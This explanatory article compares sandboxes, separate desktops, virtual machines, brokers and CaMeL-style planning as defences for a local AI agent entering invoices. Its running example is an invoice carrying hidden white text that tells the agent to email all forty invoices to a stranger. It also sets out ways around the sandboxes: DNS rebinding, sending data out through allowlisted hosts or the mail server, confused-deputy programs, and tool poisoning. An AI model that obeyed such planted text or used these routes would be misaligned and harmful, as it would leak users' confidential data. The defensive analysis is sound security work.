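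An attacker can try to get around the block on private addresses by registering a host name that the domain name system translates first into a harmless public address and then into one inside the user's network. Codex looks up the name before it allows a connection and blocks the connection if the address is private. But the address can change between the check and the connection, and OpenAI recommends a further barrier at a lower level for people who expect such attacks.

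A list of allowed hosts restricts where data goes but not what the data contains. For an encrypted web connection, a program gives the proxy the host's name, and the proxy opens a channel and passes along bytes it can't read. Holloran titles a section of his article "The allowlist is also a channel", and OpenAI's example policy illustrates the problem. It allows all subdomains of GitHub, where anyone can open a free account and store files. A planted instruction could include the login token for an attacker's account, and the command would upload the invoices to an approved host.

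A proxy can read encrypted traffic if the programs that connect through it accept its certificate, but it would then need different rules for each service about which uploads are legitimate. The bookkeeper's mail server, which delivers to any address, has the same limitation.

### Codex, Claude Code and MXC

The three systems start from different defaults.

| | Codex | Claude Code | MXC process container on Windows |
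|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No | The developer decides |
| Files that commands can change | Working folder and temporary folders | Working folder, a temporary folder and any the user adds | Folders the policy lists as writable |
| Files that commands can read | Nearly all the user's files | Most of the machine, including login keys | Folders the policy lists, and some system files |
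| Network | Off | Through a proxy whose list starts empty | Blocked |
| Runs directly on Windows | Yes | No | Yes |

Codex and Claude Code let commands read files across much of the disk because developers' tools look for libraries and settings all over it. This is safer with a local model because a command's output stays in the laptop's memory, as long as none of the agent's other tools can send it out. With a remote model, the output leaves the machine in the next prompt, even if the command had no network access.

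Codex also protects a few locations inside the folder it may change. The subfolders that hold Git's records and Codex's own settings stay read-only. Git can run scripts from its subfolder during ordinary operations, so a command that could write there could leave a script that runs outside the sandbox when the user later uses Git.

A beta feature described in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets users limit more narrowly what Codex can read. A profile marks each path as "read", "write" or "deny". A rule for a more specific path overrides one for a broader path, and "deny" wins if two rules name the same path. A user can deny the whole Documents folder and then allow one folder within it, which is close to what the bookkeeper needs. If Codex can't enforce a direct write rule on the current system, it rejects the rule, so the user doesn't rely on a limit that isn't enforced.

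Claude Code's sandbox works on macOS, Linux and WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. The user has to turn it on. By default, sandboxed commands can still read the files that hold login keys for other computers and for Amazon's cloud service, and they inherit any passwords in Claude Code's environment variables. Anthropic provides settings to block both. The built-in file tools run outside the sandbox. Some shell commands can too, because Claude can ask the user for permission to rerun a command outside the sandbox if the settings allow it.

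MXC separates the policy from the mechanism that enforces it. A developer writes a file in JSON, a text format for structured data, with the command to run and the limits on files, network and user interface. MXC chooses a backend to enforce the limits, translates the policy into that backend's settings, runs the command and returns its output. The code listed ten backends when Holmwood examined it, one of them only a placeholder. The defaults were the process container on Windows and bubblewrap on Linux, and the macOS version used Seatbelt. Other backends run the command in a virtual machine or under a separate user account, which Microsoft calls session isolation.

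The same policy file can move from a light sandbox to a strong one without a rewrite, but it protects only as far as the chosen backend can enforce it. The blog post *MXC(Microsoft Execution Containers)* (demondelap1ace, 2026) described the policy in the June preview as a statement of intent, because some backends silently ignored parts of it. At that time, Microsoft listed host filtering and denied paths as unsupported on Windows. Varlock, a tool for managing passwords and keys, worked around the lack of host filtering by having the policy send all traffic to Varlock's own proxy on the same machine.

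Microsoft made MXC generally available on 7 October 2026 and released version 1.0 of its developer kit for Rust, .NET and Node.js the same day, as CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) reported. GitHub's command-line coding agent had adopted the process container by June.

None of this depends on a remote model. Anthropic has open-sourced the package its sandbox is built on, OpenAI's test command can run any program under the Codex sandbox, and MXC's code is open too. A developer of a local agent can run the model's commands through any of them.

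### A policy for the invoice task

In plain notation, a policy for the bookkeeper's agent could look like this:

```
read     the Invoices folder
read     system libraries and the PDF software
write    a new folder called Invoice-work
deny     all other files
network  off, except the firm's mail server through the proxy
screen   no clipboard, no simulated input, no graphical calls
```

The agent extracts text from the invoice PDFs into Invoice-work and drafts the summary there. The PDFs are read-only, so a faulty command can't damage them.

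| What the command tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text of an invoice | Succeeds | The folder is readable, and the PDF software inherits the policy |
| Save the summary in Invoice-work | Succeeds | The folder is writable |
| Delete an invoice | The kernel refuses | The Invoices folder is read-only |
| Open a tax return or a login key | The kernel refuses | No rule allows the path |
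| Connect directly to the stranger's server | The kernel refuses | The command has no direct network connection |
| Request the stranger's server through the proxy | The proxy refuses | The host isn't on the list |
| Email the summary to the owner | Succeeds | The mail server is on the list |
| Email all forty invoices to the stranger | Succeeds | The message goes through the same mail server |
| Type an amount into the accounting program | The kernel refuses | The policy forbids simulated input |

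The sandbox blocks several versions of the theft but allows the version in the white text. The mail connection adds another risk. A command that sends mail needs the bookkeeper's mail password, and if the agent program puts the password in the sandbox, any command can use it. Many firms send and receive mail on the same host, so a command could also read her inbox unless the proxy restricts the port as well as the host.

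She can close this gap by taking the mail server off the list. The agent then writes the summary to Invoice-work, and she attaches it to a message and sends it herself. Because the agent has no network access, a command that follows the planted instruction fails regardless of how the model interprets that instruction. Sending the summary herself takes perhaps a minute a month, which seems worthwhile to protect forty confidential documents. Removing the mail server isn't an option for someone who wants an agent to answer mail all day.

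### Why the accounting program's window stays out of reach

The agent also cannot enter the invoices under this policy, which blocks the operations the agent needs to see and control the accounting program's window. Those operations would let a command act through programs outside the sandbox.

Deleting the line about the screen doesn't solve the problem, and its effect depends on the system. A program in an AppContainer runs at a low trust level, and Windows blocks it from sending input to the windows of ordinary programs. On Windows, Codex by default starts its commands on a private desktop, a separate set of windows that doesn't include the accounting program. But on Linux desktops that use the older X11 display system, a command that can connect to the display can usually watch and control every window on it, including the bookkeeper's mail and browser.

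Even if the operating system could give the agent access to only the accounting window, the agent could get around the file rules by opening a tax return through the program's "Open" dialog. The accounting program would then be a confused deputy, and because it runs outside the sandbox, the rules on the agent's commands would not apply to it.

She could instead start the accounting program inside the sandbox. It would inherit the policy, and its "Open" dialog couldn't reach the tax returns. But it would need graphical calls, write access to the company's accounts and perhaps a connection to a licence server, and an old program may fail if Windows denies it something its developers assumed it would have. The agent would still need a screen to operate it on. If that screen is the bookkeeper's own desktop, her mail window can take the focus halfway through an entry.

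Developers put screen control in a separate tool with its own permissions, outside the command sandbox, as OpenAI does with Codex. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends process isolation for coding agents that need quick responses, but warns that it may be too limiting for automation that needs its own desktop. For such work, Microsoft proposes a separate Windows session with its own user account, clipboard and input devices.

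## The case for giving the agent its own account, desktop or virtual machine

On a bookkeeper's own desktop, a program that can operate the accounting window can usually operate her mail and browser too. Supporters of a separate desktop want to keep these out of the agent's reach. If the agent works on a desktop with only the accounting program and a PDF reader, a misplaced click can't open her mail and a screenshot can't show her bank balance.

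A separate desktop also lets the bookkeeper keep working while the agent runs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *UFO2* that most agents take over the user's real mouse and keyboard, sometimes for minutes at a time while the model plans its next steps. If the bookkeeper answers an email during that time, the agent may type part of an invoice into her reply.

Microsoft adds that a separate account makes it possible to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If the agent runs under the bookkeeper's account, the Windows logs attribute its actions to her, and a reviewer can't tell from them whether she or the agent deleted an invoice.

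### What programs on one desktop share

Programs on the same desktop share the screen, keyboard focus, clipboard and one stream of mouse and keyboard input. Agents often use the clipboard to paste long text instead of typing it. Suppose the agent copies a supplier's name, and the bookkeeper then copies her bank password from a password manager. The agent pastes the password into the supplier field, and the next screenshot shows it to the model.

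Operating systems differ in how far they keep programs on one desktop apart.

| System | Who can read other windows | Who can send them input | Who can read the clipboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| X11, on older Linux desktops | Any program connected to the display | Any program connected to the display | Any program connected to the display |
| Wayland, on newer Linux desktops | Normally, programs the user has approved | Normally, programs the user has approved | Normally, the program with the keyboard focus |
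| macOS | Programs with screen recording or accessibility permission | Programs with accessibility permission | Apps in the same login session |
| Windows | Most programs, without a prompt | Programs at the same trust level or a higher one | Most programs in the same session |

X11 dates from the 1980s and treats every program that connects to it as trusted. Under Wayland, a program called the compositor draws all the windows and passes each program only the input meant for it. Older programs run on Wayland desktops through a built-in X11 server, where they can usually observe one another.

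Windows stops a less trusted program from sending input to a more trusted one. But nearly everything a user starts runs at the same trust level, so this rule doesn't stop an agent from sending input to the mail program. Windows can also create a second desktop within one session, which keeps the agent's windows apart from the user's, but the two desktops normally share a clipboard.

Wayland and macOS protect an open accounting window from ordinary programs. They protect it much less from an agent that uses the screen, because the user has to grant the agent permissions that lift this protection before it can work. A separate desktop limits what the agent can reach with those permissions.

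### Four arrangements, from weakest to strongest

| Arrangement | What the agent gets for itself | What it still shares with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Second desktop, same account | Windows, keyboard focus, input | Files, saved passwords, network, kernel |
| Separate account and session | Also a clipboard, personal settings and stored secrets | Programs and folders open to every account, network, kernel |
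| Container with its own display server | Also a view of the files, processes and network | Kernel |
| Virtual machine | Also a kernel | The hypervisor, and whatever the user connects |

The order reflects how much an attacker inside would have to defeat to reach the rest of the computer, not what the user puts inside. A misled agent can steal more from a virtual machine where the bookkeeper has signed in to her mail than from a separate account where she hasn't.

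### A second desktop under the same account

UFO2, a Microsoft research system for operating Windows programs, shows the agent's desktop in a window on the user's desktop, an arrangement Zhang and colleagues call picture-in-picture. The user can watch the agent fill in an invoice, or minimize the window and keep working.

UFO2 creates the second desktop by having the laptop connect to itself through Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for using one computer from another. Windows opens another session with its own queues of mouse and keyboard events. The agent's clicks stay in that session, and a dialog that takes focus on one desktop doesn't affect the other. A small program on the main desktop exchanges encrypted messages with the agent, so the user can follow its progress, answer a question or cancel the task.

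Programs on the second desktop inherit the user's identity, credentials, settings and network context. This is convenient because the accounting program opens with the bookkeeper's usual settings and may not ask her to sign in again. But the agent can also open her tax returns there, or start her mail program and send the invoice folder to the stranger.

Zhang and colleagues compare the window that holds the agent's desktop to a sandbox and write that it contains side effects. It does contain stray clicks and focus changes, but not file changes such as deletions, because the agent's desktop and the user's use the same disk under the same account. The team ran its experiments inside isolated virtual machines and measured how often UFO2 completed tasks in more than 20 Windows programs, so the results don't show how well the separate desktop contains an agent.

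Linux users can build something similar with a second X11 server that draws to memory instead of a monitor. An agent connected to it sees only the windows on that server. But if the agent's commands run under the user's account, they can normally read the file that holds the main display's access key and connect to that display too.

### A separate account on Windows

Giving the agent its own account allows ordinary file permissions to distinguish it from the user. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) described the agent workspace, then in private preview, as "a parallel and separate desktop". Each agent has its own account, and the workspace runs in its own Windows session. Microsoft considers this more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. The feature is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the computer. In the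 preview, Windows could warn the user at shutdown that someone else was still using the PC.

If she refuses the agent's request for her Documents folder and the five others that Windows offers to share, the agent can't open her files there. It can still open any folder that every signed-in user can open, such as the public profile, and start any program available to all users. Many desktop programs are installed that way, so the agent could probably start both the old accounting program and the mail program without further setup. An administrator can limit this by installing a program only for particular people or only for an agent.

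Many agents connect to tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. When an agent finds such a server through Windows' own registry, Windows also runs the server in a separate session under an agent account by default.

MXC's session isolation creates an account for a single run. In the June preview of its code, Holmwood found these steps:

1. MXC asks Windows to create a new user.
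2. It shares the folders that the caller requests with that user.
3. It starts a session and runs the command in it.
4. It stops the session and deletes the user.

The new user has a different identity, so Windows by default denies it access to the caller's profile folder, personal settings, login token and secrets that Windows encrypted for the caller. Browsers often encrypt saved passwords this way.

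A careless folder request, such as one for the whole drive, can undo much of this protection because access to a folder extends to everything below it. The preview ignores requests for the top level of a drive, the Windows folder and a few similar locations. Its developers call this filter an emergency measure. Because it compares the text of the path, a request that uses an old-style short name or a link can get past it. Holmwood also notes that one can't tell from the preview code how much privilege Windows gives the new user on the rest of the machine.

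To use the accounting program, the agent also needs a session with a desktop it can see and operate. Microsoft said in June 2026 that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions, which suit long scripts but not clicking. In a copy of Microsoft's project documentation from August, session isolation still required a preview build of Windows and was not listed as a stable backend. CodeReport Global lists Windows sessions among the backends of October's version 1.0, but it remains unclear whether interactive ones have shipped. According to *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026), the management policies that Microsoft promised "soon" in October are for process containers. The agent workspace has an interactive desktop, but the workspace was still experimental when Microsoft updated its description in December 2025.

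A bookkeeper, for example, can already create a second account on Windows, macOS or Linux, share her invoice folder with it and start the agent there. But when she switches back to her own account, the agent's session moves to the background, where screenshots and simulated clicks often stop working. This setup therefore suits a task that runs over lunch better than one that runs while she uses the computer.

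### A container with the whole desktop inside

Linux containers, like bubblewrap, use namespaces to separate a group of programs, but that isn't enough for programs with windows. Huang, Asch and colleagues (2026) point out in *TClone* that if a program in a container draws through the host's display server, its windows, input state and clipboard remain on the host. TClone therefore runs a Wayland compositor inside each container, so each has its own pointer, windows and clipboard. It sends the picture to the user over an encrypted web connection.

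TClone is designed mainly to copy a running desktop. Before a task, it records the state of the user's workspace and makes a copy for the agent, with the same programs open. The agent works in the copy while the user continues in the original. If the agent enters an invoice twice, the user can discard the copy or return it to an earlier state. An agent can also try several approaches in parallel copies and keep the one that worked.

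To make a copy, TClone briefly pauses the original, records its processes and rebuilds them in a new container. The two containers share most memory pages until one of them changes a page, when the kernel gives that container a private version. Files are shared in a similar way. TClone saves a permanent snapshot to disk in the background after the copy starts running, so the pause doesn't grow with the size of the workspace.

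Huang and colleagues compared this with copying virtual machines under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and with CRIU, a tool that saves and restores running containers. They ran about 600 tasks from two sets of tests on a desktop computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 32 GB of memory.

| | Compared with KVM | Compared with CRIU |
|---|---|---|
| Making a copy | Up to 4.9 times faster | Up to 3.4 times faster |
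| Finishing a whole task | Up to 1.9 times faster | Up to 1.5 times faster |

With 16 copies running at once, copying took about 10 seconds with TClone and more than 50 with CRIU. TClone used about 9 GB of memory, and CRIU used about 14 GB.

These gains matter most for agents that make copies throughout a task. The bookkeeper needs only one copy before the agent starts, so saving a few seconds would hardly matter to her. Memory use might matter, because a local model would compete with the containers for the laptop's memory, whereas the agents in these tests called a remote model, GPT-5.5.

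A copy of a user's workspace also contains everything in the original, including logged-in browser sessions. TClone limits what each copy can access by giving it a security profile. Huang and colleagues recorded which files and system calls an application used while a person operated it, and TClone blocks the rest. The unrestricted system offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files, while the tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and a tiny fraction of the files. One problem is that agents also use automation tools, such as Python scripts, which don't appear in these recordings.

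All the containers share the host's kernel, so a bug in that kernel could let a program escape from its container. TClone requires a modified Linux kernel and copies Linux desktops, so it wouldn't help with an accounting program that runs only on Windows. Discarding a copy doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment, but TClone can hold back the agent's external actions until the user approves them. It also closes connections to outside servers when it makes a copy.

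### Virtual machines and the files they need

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the hypervisor keeps the virtual machine's memory and disk separate from the host's. To reach the bookkeeper's tax returns, a program inside would have to break through the hypervisor or use a connection that somebody opened on purpose.

Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a shipped product for office work, runs its agent inside a full Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, as Holmwood describes. It also uses a system-call filter and a list of permitted network hosts. The virtual machine contains the agent's commands but not its clicks, because Cowork's screen control operates apps on the user's own desktop. A Windows accounting program needs a virtual machine that runs Windows, such as the disposable Windows Sandbox that OpenAI rejected for Codex. The setup that deterred OpenAI is less work when the agent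 needs only one program and one folder.

Files can enter a virtual machine through a shared folder or as copies, and MXC's preview used both methods. Its Windows Sandbox backend shares host folders with the virtual machine as read-only or writable. If the bookkeeper shared her invoices this way, the agent would see a new invoice as soon as it arrived. If the folder were writable, the agent could also delete her only original.

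Another backend, NanVix, starts a very small operating system and gives it copies of the files. NanVix copies the writable files back when the program ends normally, but leaves the originals unchanged if the program crashes or runs out of time. A program that exits with an error still counts as ending normally, so half-finished changes can replace good files.

The clipboard and the network can also connect the virtual machine to the host. Windows Sandbox shares its clipboard with the host unless the user turns this off. MXC's backend for Windows Sandbox passes commands in and results out over the network, so it has to enable the network, and it then sets firewall rules that block every address except the host's. Those rules are inside the virtual machine, so an agent that gained administrator rights there could remove them. In the preview, the backend also reused the same virtual machine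 for successive commands, so a script planted by a malicious invoice could still have been there when the agent opened the next invoice.

Full virtual machines take time to start and reserve a lot of memory. Micro-VMs start faster and use less memory because they leave out most of a normal operating system. Microsoft recommends them for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code, partly because language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. Hyperlight, one of the micro-VMs in the MXC preview, runs Python code and returns to a saved clean state before each run. It could extract text from the invoices, but it has no Windows desktop on which to run the accounting program.

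Microsoft also hosts Windows desktops for agents in its own data centres. An agent that goes wrong there can't damage the laptop. But the invoices have to leave the laptop, and the bookkeeper may have chosen a local model to keep them on it.

### The invoices on a separate desktop

Suppose the bookkeeper sets up a Windows virtual machine for the agent. At first it has none of her programs or files, so the agent can't do any of her work. She installs the accounting program, which may need a second licence, and signs in. She shares the invoice folder as read-only. The program also needs the company's accounts, either as a file or through a connection to the firm's server. If the agent is to email the summary, she has to set up her mail account too.

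| What she connects | Why the task needs it | What a misled agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder, read-only | To read the forty invoices | Copy any of them to wherever it can send data |
| Accounting program, signed in as her | To enter the invoices | Approve payments or reopen closed months, if her login allows it |
| Company accounts, writable | To keep the new entries | Change or delete earlier records |
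| Mail account | To send the summary | Send the invoices to the stranger, or read password resets |

The agent can't reach her tax returns, login keys or browser because she never connected them, which is a large improvement over running it on her own desktop. The bad invoice could still lead to theft, though, because a mail program works the same way inside a virtual machine. As with the process sandbox, the simplest remedy is for her to leave the mail account out and send the summary herself.

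A separate account on her laptop would need much the same preparation. The accounting program may already be available there, but the new account would have none of her settings or saved passwords. She would have to sign in again and share the folder with the company's financial records.

If the accounts are in a single file, the virtual machine, unlike the process sandbox, lets her give the agent a copy, turn off the network and have it enter the invoices. She then checks the new entries against the PDFs and replaces the original file with the copy. If the agent misread a 3 as an 8 or entered an invoice twice, she can delete the copy and run the task again. She mustn't enter anything in the original in the meantime, because ordinary tools for merging documents can't combine two versions of an accounting database. Some programs also won't start without a connection to their licence server.

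If the accounts are on the firm's server, she can't work this way, because each entry takes effect as soon as the agent saves it and deleting the virtual machine doesn't remove it.

The agent's new Windows account also doesn't give it a separate login in the accounting program. If that program supports several users, the bookkeeper can give the agent a login that lets it enter invoices but not approve payments. If the program has only one login, the agent can do everything that login allows.

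## The case for narrow operations instead of free use of the shell and the screen

If the agent can use the bookkeeper's mail account, neither a process sandbox nor a separate desktop stops it from emailing the invoices to the stranger. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes this as a general limit of sandboxing, because an injected prompt can make an agent send out sensitive data in a plausible email.

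Supporters of narrow operations apply controls to each operation and its data. For an email, the controls check who receives it and what it contains.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that narrow operations are needed because a user authorizes a task, such as summarizing some results, but the operating system grants access to files, network connections and the power to start other programs. Each of these has ordinary uses, but a misled agent can combine them into actions far outside the task.

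### Capabilities and brokers

A capability is a reference to an object that also carries permission to use it in particular ways. A program can't invent one and has to receive it from a program that already holds it. An open file works like this on most systems. Suppose a parent program opens one invoice for reading and passes the open file to a child program that has no other access to the disk. The child can read that invoice, but it can't open a tax return on the same disk even if it knows the path.

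Capabilities would have prevented the accident in Hardy's story, where a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output and the compiler overwrote it. With capabilities, the user would have had to pass the compiler an open file instead of a name, and he couldn't have passed the billing file because he had no right to open it.

Sending an email is an action rather than a file, so it needs a broker, a trusted program that receives requests from a confined one, checks them and performs those it allows. The broker keeps the mail password, and the agent holds only the right to request one kind of message. For the invoice task, the operations could look like this:

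| Operation | What the model supplies | What the broker supplies or checks |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | A number from 1 to 40 | The folder, and read-only access |
| Enter an invoice | Invoice number, supplier, date and amount | New entries only, in an open month, for a known supplier, with no repeated invoice number |
| Email the summary | The text | The owner's address, no attachments, one message per task |

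Even if the white text misleads the model, the model has no operation that accepts an address or an attachment. It can copy details from the invoices into the summary, but the summary goes to the owner. The broker can't check whether an amount is correct, so a wrong sum on a supplier's invoice may still get into the accounts.

AgenticOS is a design proposal for an operating system built this way. Before an agent starts, it submits a list of the files, destinations and tools it needs and the points where a person must confirm. The system then creates interfaces only for those. A gateway holds the passwords and keys and accepts structured requests such as "SendMessage" instead of a raw network connection. Zhao and colleagues warn that the permitted operations must not together recreate general access. For instance, an accounting operation that runs any database query would give the agent all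 the company's records.

A broker can run on an existing operating system. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that runs agents on an ordinary computer and treats the model's tool calls as proposals. The application that hosts the agent authorizes each call before it runs. Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee of safety, and a broad tool such as a shell is still broad when its calls need authorization.

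### Operations that apps publish

Somebody has to write the broker's operations for each program. Operating system makers want app developers to do this by publishing their apps' actions in a form that agents can call.

Apple's App Intents framework lets a developer declare an action and the type of each argument, so that Siri or the Shortcuts app can run it. The developer can require the user to unlock the device or confirm the action first. A Mac also has a command that runs a shortcut by name, so a local agent could use a shortcut that its user has built from such actions.

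Android's equivalent is AppFunctions. A developer marks a function such as "create task" and declares its arguments, for instance a title, a due time and a place. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, Android indexes these declarations, and agents can look them up and call the functions on the device. A caller needs a special permission to run functions in another app, and users can restrict or block that access in the system settings. In May 2026 the feature was still experimental. Only a limited number of apps and agents could use all of it, and Google was privately testing the connection to its own assistant, Gemini.

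In one of Google's examples, an assistant finds a recipe in a friend's email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. The permission determines whether the assistant may call the two apps. It doesn't track the text passed between them, so a stranger's email could just as easily supply the input to the shopping list app.

Windows apps can publish operations through Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, and Microsoft opened a public preview of its support for them in November 2025. Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) sets conditions for listing a server in the Windows registry of MCP servers. Developers must sign the server's code, declare the privileges it needs and keep its tool definitions fixed while it runs. Keeping the definitions fixed hinders tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions to the model in a tool's description.

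Origin's *ODR* (2026), a security company's analysis of the preview, reports that Windows acts as a broker between the agent and the server. Windows identifies the agent from its process, certificate and package details, asks the user whether this agent may use this server, and stores the answer in a database. A built-in list blocks the command prompt and PowerShell from calling servers, presumably because either could be acting for any program. The preview came with 11 servers, including ones for searching files, changing settings and managing windows. Developers can leave their servers out of the registry, in which case these checks don't apply.

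Access to files is less precise. Microsoft grants it to the app that hosts the agent, so if the bookkeeper lets one server read her files, every other server the app uses can read them too. The servers run in a separate session but can still use the internet, so a carelessly written PDF server could upload invoices she meant to share only with the accounting server.

Windows checks which agent calls which server, but the developer of the mail server still has to decide whether an agent may send forty invoices to an unknown address.

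### Checking the code behind a tool

A tool's description may also be wrong. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that writes text to a file, as described, but also sends usage statistics to an outside server. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so it cannot take that transfer into account.

The Brown University team's prototype starts with the tool's code. An analysis program checks every path through the code, finds each call that can touch files or the network, and lists their effects in a synopsis. For the file tool, the synopsis shows that the input can reach both the disk and the network. Before each call to the tool, the agent program compares the synopsis with a policy, such as one that allows writing in the project folder and forbids network use for confidential projects.

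The analysis runs before the model supplies a path, so by itself it would have to reject any tool that might write outside the folder. The developer therefore puts a small sandbox around the line of code that writes the file. The agent program sends limits along with each call, and the sandbox blocks any write that breaks them. A developer could forget a sandbox or tamper with the limits, so the analysis also checks that every line that writes a file is sandboxed and that no other code changes the limits.

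Adam and colleagues recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's smaller models and replayed them under four arrangements. The sessions covered three scenarios, each with one version that went as the user intended and one that went wrong. In the bad versions, the agent put a file in the wrong folder, a tool leaked usage data about confidential code, and the agent published a secret key along with a project.

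| Arrangement | Intended versions allowed | Bad versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole tool server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Three hand-picked scenarios show that the parts can work together, but they give little evidence of how often the method would fail in use. The test also assumed that a correct policy already existed for each request. The prototype handles only tools written in Rust, while many are in Python or JavaScript, where this kind of analysis is harder. The analysis also can't cover what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services.

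Such a check could reveal to the bookkeeper that an accounting tool uploads her invoices to its maker. It helps less against the white text because the prototype limits network access only by domain.

### Fixing the plan before the model reads an invoice

The white text works because the same model reads the invoices and decides what to do next. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing these jobs between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads the documents. A quarantined model reads the documents and has no tools. Its answers go into named slots, which the privileged model can refer to without reading their contents.

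*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a weakness in this design that Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, fixes. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and an instruction hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows the steps the user wanted but sends the document to the wrong person.

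In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from others keeps all their sources, and only people who may read all of those values may read the result. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, a small function that allows or refuses the call. DeepMind's researchers call these labels capabilities, although they are tags on data, not handles that a program can use.

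One common policy for outgoing data appears in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026): a call may send data out only if every recipient may read it. If R(v) is the set of people who may read a value v, the rules for combining and sending data are:

```
R(a combined with b) = R(a) ∩ R(b)
send v to the group T only if T ⊆ R(v)
```

For the bookkeeper's request, the privileged model might write this plan:

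```
entries = []
for file in list_folder("Invoices"):
    text  = read_pdf(file)
    entry = ask_quarantined_model("supplier, date, amount", text)
    enter_invoice(entry)
    entries.append(entry)
send_email(to=owner, body=make_table(entries))
```

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `owner` | The bookkeeper's request | Anyone |
| `text` and `entry` | One invoice, untrusted | The bookkeeper and the owner |
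| The table in the email | All forty invoices, untrusted | The bookkeeper and the owner |

The policy for `send_email` requires an address from a trusted source and a recipient who is allowed to read everything in the message. The summary meets both requirements. When the interpreter reaches the bad invoice, the hidden white sentence goes to the quarantined model, which can return only a supplier, a date and an amount. The plan contains no step that attaches files, and the hidden sentence can't add one.

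Suppose the bookkeeper had asked the agent to send the summary to the address on the folder's cover sheet, and the stranger had altered that sheet. The plan would take the address from a file, so the address would be labeled as coming from an untrusted source. The policy would block the call or require her approval.

The protection depends on having the right policy for the task. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes an email policy that requires a trusted subject and body but accepts an address taken from an untrusted message. This policy suits sending a fixed reminder to an address found in an email. It would block the bookkeeper's summary, because the amounts come from invoices, and it would allow a fixed message to any address in an invoice.

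A stranger can still influence the values themselves. If the quarantined model returns 9,800 instead of 980, the wrong amount enters the accounts, even though its label correctly shows that it came from an invoice. The supplier's name is free text, so it could carry a sentence such as "urgent, call this number" into the owner's summary unless the plan checks names against a list.

CaMeL also can't handle a request whose steps are written in a document, such as "do what the owner's last email asks", because the privileged model must finish the plan without reading the email. Fides, a related system, lets the planner choose one action at a time while hiding untrusted results from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports that Fides completed a wide range of test tasks with a modest loss of usefulness.

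CaMeL applies its policies only when the program reaches a call. If the policy refuses the email, the agent has already entered forty invoices. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before it starts. Their software turns the plan into a map of every step and branch, and a model checker, a program that searches all routes through such a map, tests it against rules in temporal logic. One of their rules concerns payments:

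```
AG( call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted) )
```

AG means "at every point on every route". The rule rejects any plan that could make a payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data. It would reject every plan to pay the bookkeeper's suppliers automatically, because the amounts come from the suppliers' invoices. When a plan fails, the checker returns the route that breaks the rule, and the privileged model can try to repair the plan. Because the number of times a loop will run isn't known in advance, the checker allows for any number and sometimes rejects a safe plan.

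*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) also checks programs before they run. It has agents write in Scala, whose compiler can verify what each piece of code can access. This lets agents define their own functions, which CaMeL's restricted Python forbids.

Dividing the work between two models also helps people who run a model locally. Planning is the harder job, and the planner receives only the user's request. As Willison points out, a remote model could write the plan while a small model on the user's own device reads the private data. The remote provider would learn that the bookkeeper enters invoices and emails the owner, but not who her suppliers are or what she owes them.

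### Planning for a screen the planner can't see

The step `enter_invoice` in the plan above works only if the accounting program offers such an operation. An agent that works through the screen normally reads the screen before every action, so text on it can change what the agent does next. A planner that can't read the screen can't locate the buttons or detect whether a dialog has opened.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for everything it expects might appear on the screen. At each branch point, a quarantined model describes the screen. A second call checks the description against a prediction, such as "the new invoice form is open", and returns true or false. The program then takes the matching branch and clicks at coordinates that the quarantined model has found. The planner wrote all the branches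 beforehand, so text on the screen can't add an action.

These plans average 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines, 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL's plans on tasks with typed tools. About half of the steps are fallbacks that a given run never uses.

Foerster and colleagues measured the effect on OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop programs. UI-TARS, a small open model, completed 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks by itself. With a larger model writing plans for it, it completed 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts. Isolation reduced the number of completed tasks more for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model. It completed 109 tasks by itself, and the isolated version completed 31 of those on the first attempt and 62 within five.

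The figures for several attempts apply only if someone can recognise the successful attempt and the failed ones do no harm. In live accounts, a failed attempt can leave a wrong entry, so the bookkeeper should be guided by the first-attempt figures. Extra attempts become useful if she works on a copy of the accounts that she can discard. Her task also involves several programs, and UI-TARS completed only 11 of 100 such tasks within three attempts.

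All these models date from 2025, and newer planners should do better. On one set of 60 tasks, changing the screen-reading model shifted the success rate by only about three percentage points, while changing the planner made a large difference. This supports using a small local model to read the screen, but not to plan. The three open-weight planners tested were all too large for an ordinary laptop.

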